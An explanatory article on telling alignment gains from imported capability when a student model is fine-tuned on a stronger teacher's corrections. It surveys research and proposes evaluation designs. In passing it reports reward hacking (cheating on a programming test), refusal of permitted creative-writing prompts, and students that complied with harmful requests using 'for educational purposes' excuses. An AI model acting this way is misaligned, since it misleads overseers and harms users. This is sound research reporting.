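# Telling alignment gains from imported capability in training on a stronger model's corrections

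## What correction data is, and why a gain from it is ambiguous

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant in post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to reproduce given answers token by token.

Correction data are SFT examples in which an improved answer to a prompt replaces a faulty one. Often a stronger model, the teacher, writes the improved answers, and a weaker model, the student, trains on them. This is a form of distillation, which means training a student on a teacher's outputs so that it acquires the teacher's behaviour or abilities.

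One use of correction data is alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers and users intend. Suppose a student gives fewer dangerous answers on a safety test after training on corrections. It may have become more inclined to behave well. It may also have acquired some of the teacher's knowledge, since a model with more medical knowledge gives fewer dangerous medical answers whatever its inclinations. Or it may have picked up little more than the teacher's style, as critics of imitation training have warned. The test score can be the same in all these cases, but each gives different reasons to expect good or bad behavior on subjects the corrections didn't cover.

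### From draft to training example

The developer starts with a set of prompts, for instance questions from patients. The student answers each one, and its answer serves as the draft. The developer then hands the prompt and the draft to the teacher with instructions for rewriting, and the teacher returns a correction. Finally the developer fine-tunes the student on the pairs of prompt and correction. (Some methods have the student revise its own drafts, which takes the teacher out of the process.)

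The rewriting instructions determine much of what can change between a draft and its correction. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) told the rewriter to be medically accurate and safe, to stay within 25 percent of the original length, and to keep the format and tone. Without such limits, length and tone can change along with the content.

The quantity that SFT minimises, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{D}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

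Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the answer to reproduce, in this case the correction. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over it. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with those weights writes exactly $y$ when given $x$. Because the model writes token by token, the logarithm splits into a sum over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

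$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each term, with its sign reversed, measures surprise. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain it as a code length: a token to which the model gave probability one half costs one bit to transmit, and a token with probability 1/64 costs six.

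The draft does not appear in the formula. In plain SFT the student gets only a better answer to imitate, with no information about what was wrong with its own.

### Aligner, an early system built on corrections

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, put the draft back in. They trained a separate model that receives a question and an answer and writes the corrected answer, and they placed it behind an existing "upstream" model whose weights they left alone. With $y_o$ for the original answer, $y_c$ for the correction, $\mathcal{M}$ for the dataset of question, answer and correction, and $\mu_\phi$ for the correcting model with weights $\phi$, the loss is

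$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Aligner}}(\phi,\mathcal{M}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\big[\log \mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\big]$$

The Aligner loss is the SFT loss with the draft added to the input, and implementing it requires changing one line of SFT code. The probability that the upstream model and the corrector together produce $y_c$ is at least the probability that the upstream model writes $y_o$ and the corrector turns it into $y_c$. Taking negative logarithms of both shows that the SFT loss of the combined system is at most the Aligner loss plus a term that does not depend on $\phi$. Lowering the Aligner loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the SFT loss.

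The drafts came from open models of 7 to 33 billion parameters, such as Alpaca-7B and the Vicuna series. Crowd workers wrote 27.10 percent of the corrections, GPT-4 wrote 43.19 percent and Llama2-70B-Chat wrote 6.69 percent. The rest are presumably answers that the team kept unchanged because they already met its principles. About half of the target answers thus came from models much stronger than the ones that wrote the drafts. The team instructed these stronger models to neutralise harmful content with as few changes as possible and to bring in no outside information. But the worked example in the instructions stretches this rule by turning a draft about taking revenge for an embarrassment into advice to work on one's confidence and self-worth, which the draft at most hints at.

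Across 11 upstream models, the 7-billion-parameter corrector raised harmlessness by an average of 23.8 percent and helpfulness by 21.9 percent on two sets of safety questions. It also raised scores on HumanEval (programming) by 2.9 percent, MMLU (general knowledge) by 1.9 percent and MATH (competition mathematics) by 5.8 percent, although the corrections were aimed at helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Ji and colleagues credit the corrector's base model, which generalises well, and the corrector's tendency to copy answers that are already good. The mathematics gain was 12.83 percent for Llama2-7B-Chat and 0.11 percent for GPT-4, roughly as expected if the corrector were supplying skill that the weaker model lacked. But a second pass over a weak answer might help by itself, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

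Claude 2's answers also more than tripled in average length, and the model showed the largest helpfulness gains on both sets of safety questions. Llama2-70B-Chat's answers became about a quarter shorter, so longer answers cannot explain all of the gains.

Members of the same group later conceded part of the point in *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), writing that methods like Aligner depend heavily on the added model's capabilities when the task calls for capability. Their new method corrects one sentence at a time. They trained it separately on corrections of everyday answers and on corrections of mathematical solutions, where a corrector with 8 billion parameters improved Llama3-70B-Instruct's mathematics by 3.5 percent. The same procedure served for harmlessness and for mathematics, and nothing in it is specific to values, so only the content of the corrections can make a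 given run an alignment intervention.

### One correction, marked up

Medical advice shows how mixed that content can be. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) rated about one in five as high-risk. The failures included unsafe dosage advice and missing warnings or referrals to a professional.

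In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) had physicians label the faults in 888 chatbot answers, with separate labels for false content, missing information, missing questions to the patient and poor writing. According to two of their examples, a baby under three months with a fever above 38 °C needs emergency care, and salty broth can harm a newborn. In an invented case based on these facts, a parent writes that a six-week-old girl has a temperature of 38.6 °C and asks what to give her.

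| Faulty draft | Correction | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fever in babies is only dangerous above 40 °C. | In a baby under three months, a fever above 38 °C needs emergency care. | Fact |
| She is at 38.6 °C, so she is well within the safe range. | She is six weeks old and at 38.6 °C, so this applies to her. | Reasoning |
| Some salty broth will keep her hydrated. | Do not give her broth, which can harm a baby this young. | Fact, and willingness to warn |
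| Relax, every parent goes through this! | I know this is frightening. | Tone |
| Check her again in the morning. | I can't suggest a home treatment. Please take her to an emergency department now. | Willingness to refuse and to refer |

A reader can roughly sort these edits, but the loss does not distinguish between them. Suppose the student gave probability 0.02 to both "38" in the first row and "frightening" in the fourth. Each token adds $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$ to the loss. The push on the weights also starts out equally strong for both, because the slope of the loss with respect to a target token's score has magnitude one minus the token's probability, here 0.98. A token that carries a life-saving fact is therefore treated the same as one that carries the teacher's bedside manner if the student found them equally unlikely.

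Long edits also contribute more to the loss than short ones, because each token adds its own term to the sum. Replacing "40" with "38" changes a token or two, while a sympathetic opening sentence may run to twenty. Donoway and colleagues also describe how a model learns the format of answers quickly, because format is predictable, and acquires capability more slowly. An early fall in the loss on corrections may therefore reflect little more than their layout and stock phrases.

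### What each explanation predicts on new prompts

An *alignment gain* is a change in what the student tends to do, toward intended behaviour, when its abilities are held constant. Suppose a student could always say, if asked, that mixing bleach and ammonia gives off a toxic gas, but used to give cleaning tips without mentioning it. If medical corrections have made this student more inclined to warn, it should now include the warning in its cleaning tips, even though no correction dealt with cleaning, and even if its score on a chemistry quiz stays the same.

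*Imported capability* is knowledge or skill that the student lacked before training and learned from the teacher's answers. If it explains a gain, the student's answers should improve wherever the new knowledge applies. A student that has learned the three-month rule should do better both on infant fevers described in other words and on a quiz question about the rule, where there is no danger to warn about. The cleaning tips should not change. A teacher that didn't know the rule could not have produced the gain.

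*Elicitation* means bringing out an ability or behaviour that the student already had. It can improve either alignment or test performance. The warning about bleach is elicited behaviour, and many alignment gains probably come about this way. But training can also elicit medical knowledge that the student had but seldom used, which would raise its quiz scores without importing anything or changing how disposed it is to warn.

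Elicitation should need little data. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of a performance gap. Ordinary training records do not reveal it, however. Donoway and colleagues point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can start from the same score, and that accuracy and loss improve with more data in both cases. They propose to measure how much usable information training puts into the weights:

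$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The sum is the model's total log loss $\ell$ on $n$ training examples, each measured just before the model trains on it. The second term is the total log loss that the finished model, with weights $\theta^*$, would still have on $n$ fresh examples. *Bits That Count* found, across several model families and kinds of task, that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to comparable performance. In many cases, elicitation took a few bits from a single example.

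The measure is hard to apply to correction data. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the tokens that carry the answer, because format otherwise distorts the result, but in a correction written as ordinary prose those tokens aren't marked. A low reading also wouldn't show whether training had elicited knowledge or a readiness to warn.

### Whether the line can be drawn at all

A fair objection is that good behaviour consists partly of ability, so the question of how much of a gain is "really" alignment may have no answer. Honesty requires knowledge, because a model cannot truthfully report what it has no information about, and it needs some skill at judging its own reliability to admit uncertainty. Helpfulness requires skill almost by definition, and in the fever example the warning is useless without the threshold.

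The objection is right about single answers, and it does rule out reading an alignment gain off a total score. It has less force against a comparison at equal ability. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as, roughly, what a model would usually succeed at if it tried. Propensity is how often the model does the thing, given that it is able to and sees the chance. If a model gives a correct warning only where it has the relevant fact, then

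$$P(\text{warns}) = P(\text{has the fact}) \times P(\text{warns} \mid \text{has the fact})$$

Suppose a student has the relevant fact for 60 of 100 test prompts and warns in half of those, or 30 in total. After training, it gives 45 warnings. If it now has the fact for 90 prompts and still warns in half of them, the whole gain is imported or elicited knowledge. If it has the fact for the same 60 prompts but warns in three quarters of them, its propensity to warn has changed. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by asking for each fact directly, before and after training, and counting warnings only on the prompts where the student had the fact both times.

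A model may recall a fact in a quiz but fail to recall it when responding to a worried parent's story. Classifying that failure as missing ability or missing inclination is partly a matter of convention, and a study should set the convention before looking at results.

There is also evidence that capability and propensity can vary separately in practice. In *PropensityBench* (2025), models' general capability, measured by user votes on LMArena, correlated only weakly with their propensity for unsafe actions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although people may have brought harder questions to the newer models. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues model propensity as a separate quantity, with success most likely when it falls inside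 an ideal band. They report that using propensity and capability together predicts behaviour better than using capability alone.

### Why the question matters for current models

If later training overwrote whatever SFT had done to a model's conduct, the source of an SFT gain would be a minor matter. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 points the other way. In June 2026 the language model interpretability team behind Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them SFT on Gemini's own data mixture and nothing more, and compared them with the production models, which also go through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered:

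- decisions in single-prompt alignment dilemmas, and how often the model showed awareness of being in a test
- unsafe answers to harmful prompts, and refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful
- cheating on a programming task with a timing script that the model could not edit
- behaviour on 50,000 anonymised user prompts

The SFT-only models scored much like the production models across these tests, though the team had expected the scores to differ. The team does not claim that this result holds for other model families, and it acknowledges that future Gemini versions may differ.

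The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT, and commenters on the Google DeepMind post asked how much each contributed. They also asked what counted as SFT, and one suggested that Gemini's safety reinforcement learning might simply be weak.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fills part of the gap with independent work on smaller open models. It tracked the stances of Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models on 550 contested questions throughout post-training. SFT changed the stances early and strongly. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training steps. When the same model trained on another dataset, Alpaca, it barely changed in neutrality and leaned toward support. Scores on standard capability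 benchmarks did not fall. Preference training, the usual next stage, changed the stances little, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express nearly the same values. The stances did change when the models trained on preference data built to have a clear contrast in values.

Bhatia and colleagues trace the neutrality to GPT-3.5, which tended to answer such questions neutrally. Newer SFT datasets also contain other models' answers. The data for the open model Olmo 3, for example, includes answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that a student model trained on a teacher's answers also picks up some of the teacher's traits.

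## Checking whether the student copied style without substance

The suspicion that a student copies its teacher's style and little else dates from early 2023, when developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Some reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT, and the Vicuna team put theirs at 90 percent of its quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such reports by training their own imitation models and evaluating them with both human preference ratings and benchmarks with right answers, which gave conflicting results.

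### The False Promise study

The students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. Their main training set was a broad mix of ChatGPT output that people had posted online: about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with Discord bots. The amount of training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and each student trained on its data once. ChatGPT wrote these outputs from scratch rather than correcting student drafts. Training on corrections with SFT uses the same loss, since SFT doesn't use the draft, but a correction that keeps most of the student's wording would carry less of the teacher's style.

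About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 held-out prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70 percent of the students' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. But the students scored no higher than their base model on MMLU, HumanEval or Natural Questions (short factual questions about Wikipedia topics). Using a larger base model improved the scores, while adding more imitation data did not.

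The students had learned how ChatGPT's answers look. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also did so 13 percent of the time, and this rose to 81 percent after training on 150 million tokens of imitation data. A second sample from ChatGPT matched the first 83 percent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 99 percent within the first 20 million tokens. Asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best student produced an overview, a list and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong throughout. Crowd workers without expertise or much time can easily miss such errors. The team had also dropped coding prompts from the human comparison because the workers could not judge them, so the ratings and the benchmarks did not cover quite the same tasks.

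Narrow imitation worked better than broad imitation. Starting from ten sample questions, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained on only those pairs.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B, accuracy on Natural Questions (%) | LLaMA 13B, accuracy on Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT output | 10 | 15 |
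| 6,000 narrow question-answer pairs | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the larger student closed 7 of the 11 points that separated it from the teacher. But the student may not have imported those points, since a model can't work out who sang one song from knowing who sang another. The benchmark gives credit only for an exact match with the expected answer. The narrow pairs had answers of a few words, while the broad mix taught conversational paragraphs, so some of the rise, and some of the fall in the middle row, may come from answer format. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falls to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

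The students also became less toxic with more imitation data on RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how toxic a model's text is when it continues a prompt, because they had learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does. Gudibande and colleagues count this as style, but a student that behaves better without becoming more capable also fits the definition of an alignment gain, at least on that one test. Flat scores on capability benchmarks are evidence against imported capability, but they don't show whether the student's behavior changed.

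### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its tests

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, a general account of why fine-tuning might work this way. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means turning a pretrained model into an assistant, which is broader than making it behave well. It follows that a small training set should be enough, and *LIMA* used 1,000 examples with varied prompts and answers in a uniform style. If the hypothesis held without exception, every gain from corrections would come from format or elicitation, and none from imported capability.

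Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part. A language model turns its input into a vector $f_b(x)$ through many layers, and a final matrix $W_b$ turns this vector into a score for every possible next token. They froze all the layers of a base model and trained only a correction $\Delta W_b$ to the final matrix:

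$$\hat{l} = (W_b + \Delta W_b)\, f_b(x)$$

Llama 2 was trained to match the full set of next-token probabilities from its aligned chat version. Any improvement has to come from choosing differently among tokens, since nothing earlier in the network changed.

| Test | 7B: base | 7B: output layer only | 7B: fully aligned | 13B: base | 13B: output layer only | 13B: fully aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
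| AdvBench, harmful requests that succeed (%) | 66 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxigen, toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers (%) | 34 | 66 | 68 | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| GSM8K, school maths accuracy (%) | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |

The output layer alone produced all of the safety and detoxification gain and 58 percent of the maths gain. In one example, the altered model set out a shopping problem in the right steps, as the aligned model did, but wrongly added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. Most of the difference between base and aligned models lay in roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, where the output layer could imitate it almost perfectly. A student can therefore reach a perfect score on blunt harmful requests by learning how a refusal opens. But a pleasant assistant style does not by itself make a model refuse.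 The same base models, fine-tuned on *LIMA*'s 1,000 examples, complied with more than 80 percent of the harmful requests.

The frozen layers must already have carried the information that separates a harmful request from a harmless one, because a change to the last matrix cannot compute much by itself. So the safety gain looks like elicitation. It is tempting to conclude that the rest of the maths gain was new skill, but Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give reasons to doubt it. They restate the hypothesis in terms of program length:

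$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches score $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use a model with weights $\theta$. The program may contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, a pretrained model makes this length very small.

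For some tasks, the pretrained model already has the skill that training appears to add. The pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems unaided, and a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent. A program that small cannot teach arithmetic, so the skill must have been in the weights. Retraining only the output layer of Olmo3-7B gave neither a short program nor high accuracy, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to knowledge that a linear layer can read off. An evaluator can therefore use the result from Chen and colleagues to judge how deep in the network a change has to reach, but not whether the teacher supplied the skill.

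The newer result also has limits. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so every figure is an upper bound, and the study covered mathematics, translation and instruction following but no safety task. The last few points of performance can also require much longer programs: SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. Still, the method gives a usable bound for correction data. When the program is a set of training examples, its length is mostly their compressed size under the student's own predictions, so corrections that compress to a few kilobytes cannot have taught much. This compressed size is the running total of training loss that Donoway and colleagues start from.

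### Corrections with facts the student does not know

Elicitation cannot produce a fact that the student never learned. Suppose a correction gives the 38 °C threshold for infants, which the student did not learn in pretraining. The loss still rewards the student for confidently stating a precise figure. After thousands of such examples, it may learn to state precise figures in general, whether or not it knows them. Gudibande and colleagues raised this worry in 2023, citing a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, and suggested that developers might want to avoid imitating better models.

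Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this worry in *Stick to What You Know*. They broke answers from a crowd-written dataset into individual claims and checked which ones the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, already knew. A stronger model wrote five questions about each claim, and the student answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting one. About 79 percent of the factual claims counted as known. The team then built three training sets that differed in their share of known claims. All three used the same prompts, and each had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. They tested the students on biographies of 500 people and on WildHalu, which asks about 500 real-world entities.

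| Known claims in training (%) | Biographies: claims supported by evidence (%) | Biographies: number of supported claims | Biographies: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported by evidence (%) | WildHalu: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.8 | 2,679 | 214 | 84.7 | 97 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 4,268 | 13 | 78.7 | 45 |
| 0 | 39.1 | 3,680 | 4 | 79.0 | 22 |

All three students saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused much afterwards. When half the claims in those answers were unknown to the student, the harm was almost as great as when all of them were. Becker and colleagues note that the student trained within its knowledge had become more cautious, not better informed, since it made fewer supported claims in total. A similar student in the same study also refused 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, most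 of them requests for creative writing. The design did not hold constant the number of claims per training answer, which fell from 16.5 to 12.6 as the share of known claims went down.

A teacher that writes only true corrections can still make the student less willing to admit ignorance. The risk is largest for small students in technical fields. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), Llama 3.2-3B failed all five attempts at 67 percent of the questions in MedQA, a medical question set. The paper proposes giving more weight to examples the student already answers well and adding an "I don't know" marker to those it never gets right. Of the MedQA answers that the resulting model marked this way, 91 percent were wrong. Its overall accuracy was 18.5 percent, compared with 20.4 percent under ordinary SFT.

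Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, and tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on those other facts rose to 93 percent while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. A model trained only on known facts showed no such fall.

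Their remedy, self-distillation, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{SFT loss} + \lambda\, D(p_{\text{copy}},\, p_{\text{student}})$$

The copy is a frozen version of the student, saved after one pass over the known facts. The penalty $D$ grows as the student's token probabilities $p_{\text{student}}$ move away from the copy's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With the penalty, the loss of old facts shrank to about 2 points, and the student learned the new facts nearly as well as before. Where new facts are unwanted, one option is to train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. This kept accuracy on the old facts at 93 percent, and the student learned about 1 percent of the new ones.

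Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a habit of always answering explains the loss. They taught the model about invented places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others named with random codes. Learning a million facts about the places with city-like names lowered scores on real places by up to 39 points, while a million facts about the coded places lowered them by at most 4. A habit of always answering should have done equal harm in both cases, so they attribute the loss to interference between similar names. However, their test measures only whether old answers are still right, and interference does not readily explain why Becker and colleagues' students stopped refusing. Both effects could well occur in the same training run.

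They also repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction data. Ordinary SFT raised the student's score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model chooses between answers, from 38.8 to 50.5 percent, but lowered its accuracy on held-out facts from 82.0 to 79.5 percent. Preference and factual accuracy also moved in opposite directions in the False Promise study. Self-distillation raised both, to 52.3 and 85.2 percent, so the trade-off is avoidable. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a fix that takes less compute, which is to mix a few known facts into the last stage of training.

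### When skill does transfer

The 2023 result on skill no longer holds in general. Teacher models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the student base models are much stronger than LLaMA. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, keeping only traces that ended in the right answer. They compared this dataset with three others of about the same size.

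| Training data | AIME24, competition maths (%) | LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | GPQA-Diamond, graduate science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Maths with full reasoning traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| An arithmetic game with full reasoning traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

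The arithmetic game asks the player to reach a target number from a few given ones. It involves no science or programming, so what carried over to those tests was presumably procedure, such as checking a result or backtracking from a dead end. That is a real skill that style does not explain. It is less clear whether the student learned these procedures from the teacher or already had them and seldom used them. The 545-byte program is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

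Transfer also depended on how long the student was trained. After one pass over the data, it had improved in maths but little elsewhere, and it had got worse on some general tests. After eight passes, it beat the base model on most of them. The False Promise students were trained for one pass, so undertraining may partly explain their poor results, though their data, short conversational answers, was very different.

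The student also has to be strong enough. Given the same traces, a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or lost ground on every test, and its answers stayed long. It had copied the teacher's verbosity, much as earlier models copied ChatGPT's lists. Ren and colleagues suggest answer length as a rough gauge, because it rose sharply early in training for all students and fell again in those that went on to improve.

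The same training made the students less safe. Training on mathematical reasoning traces raised the share of successful attacks on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, far more than training on the same solutions without the reasoning. After training on the traces, 67 percent of the model's responses used a justification such as "for educational purposes" to comply, compared with 6 percent for the base model. Learning from a teacher can therefore improve a student's skill while making its conduct worse, so higher accuracy after training on corrections is not evidence of an alignment gain.

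A correct trace can also be wrong for a particular student. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five students on the traces of each of 11 teachers and found that neither the teacher's size nor its score reliably predicted the outcome. What did predict it was a ratio over the tokens $t_k$ of a trace:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(t_k \mid t_{<k})}$$

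The ratio divides a token's rank in the student's list of likely next tokens by its surprisal, which is the same quantity as the SFT loss. A low ratio is good because it means the student assigns the tokens low probability but still ranks them near the top of its list, so the trace brings something new in a form the student can absorb. Across students, the ratio's rank correlation with later maths performance averaged 0.86 in absolute value.

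*Beyond Imitation* (2026) approaches the same problem by giving a student part of a correct trace and counting how often it finishes correctly. The kind of teacher also matters. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 18.7 points higher than its base model on summary quality after learning from a reasoning model. After learning from a non-reasoning model of the same size as the reasoning model, it scored 0.6 points higher than its base model, which is within the noise.

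Reinforcement learning after SFT further complicates the attribution. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on eight three-line examples of sums with wrong answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then trained it with rewards for correct answers on GSM8K. It reached 69.3 percent, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The same reward training reached 35.0 percent without any SFT and 60.7 percent after SFT on the full set of correct solutions. The eight examples had taught the model only layout, which was enough for the reward training to work. This is one small model on one dataset, but it suggests that a student tested only after reinforcement learning may not owe its reasoning to what the corrections said.

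### Pairing preference ratings with accuracy tests

To find out whether a gain is cosmetic, an evaluator needs preference ratings and accuracy tests for the same student before and after training. The ratings can come from people or from a judge model, provided the judge model is not biased toward the teacher's style. The accuracy tests should cover the domain of the corrections and at least one domain outside it. If the corrections are about infant fever, the tests might be a quiz on fever in babies and another on household chemicals.

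| Preference | Accuracy inside the domain | Accuracy outside it | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | Copied style, or a change in conduct that quizzes cannot detect |
| Up | Up | Flat | Knowledge or skill in the domain, imported or elicited |
| Up | Up | Up | General skill, or a better grasp of the answer format |
| Up | Up or flat | Down | Lost facts, or a clash between the new style and the test format |

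It helps to split the in-domain quiz into facts that the corrections state, asked in new words, and facts from the same field that no correction mentions. If only the stated facts improve, the student probably learned them from the teacher. If both improve equally, elicitation or format is the more likely cause. Evaluators can easily control for format by giving the untrained student a few worked examples in the prompt and grading answers on content instead of exact wording.

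The quiz outside the domain should include questions that the student answered correctly before training, so that the evaluator can detect lost facts. The evaluator should also count refusals separately and report the number of correct claims along with the percentage, because a student that declines 214 of 500 questions can look more accurate than one that declines 4, even if it makes fewer correct claims. With long reasoning traces, a student tested only at one early checkpoint can look like a mere imitator, so it helps to test at several points in training.

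The pattern in the table's top row is the hardest to interpret because an alignment gain can produce it as easily as copied lists and a confident tone can. The False Promise students showed this pattern, and their behavior on toxicity had changed. An evaluator who finds it can rule out a large transfer of knowledge or skill in the tested domains, but then has to check how the student acts when a prompt gives it the chance to behave badly.

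## Changing the strength of the teacher

Training the same student again with a different teacher can also show where a gain came from. If the student gives fewer dangerous answers because it learned medicine from the teacher, a teacher that knows less medicine should produce a smaller gain.

An ablation is an experiment that changes one ingredient of training, and each version of the training is an arm. In this ablation, the arms differ in which model writes the corrections: one weaker than the student, one about as able as the student (usually a copy of it), or one stronger. The prompts, drafts, rewriting instructions and training settings stay the same.

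### Reading the pattern of results

In the case of the parent whose six-week-old has a fever, a weak teacher that never learned the three-month rule can still remove the false reassurance and send the parent to a doctor. A strong teacher can do the same and also state the rule. If both students become equally likely to refer such parents to a doctor, the rule did not produce the gain. If only the strong teacher's student improves, the rule may be the reason. But the strong teacher probably also writes more clearly and follows the rewriting instructions more closely, and those differences could explain the improvement too.

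An evaluator therefore has to measure ability as well as conduct in every arm.

| Conduct score | Ability score | Likely reading | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises about equally under every teacher | Flat | Alignment gain | Whether a style common to all the corrections impressed the judge |
| Rises with teacher strength | Rises with teacher strength | Imported capability, at least in part | Whether the student already had the ability, and whether the stronger teachers also set a better example |
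| Rises with teacher strength | Flat | Stronger teachers set a better example or wrote more persuasively | Which of the two |
| Rises under a stronger teacher | Falls | Changed conduct, with damage to ability | Whether the student is safer only because it can do less |

A quiz on the subject of the corrections is the best way to rank the teachers, because a model with higher general scores may know less about, for example, infant fever. The arm whose teacher is only as strong as the student is a better baseline than the untrained student, because it includes the effects of the training itself.

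### The teacher behind a gain from reinforcement learning

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, used teacher strength to explain a gain that developers had credited to a training method. The method was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which many developers apply after SFT. A model called the critic compares two answers to each prompt and marks the better one, and the student then trains on these preferences. Sharma and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for this step, which minimises

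$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

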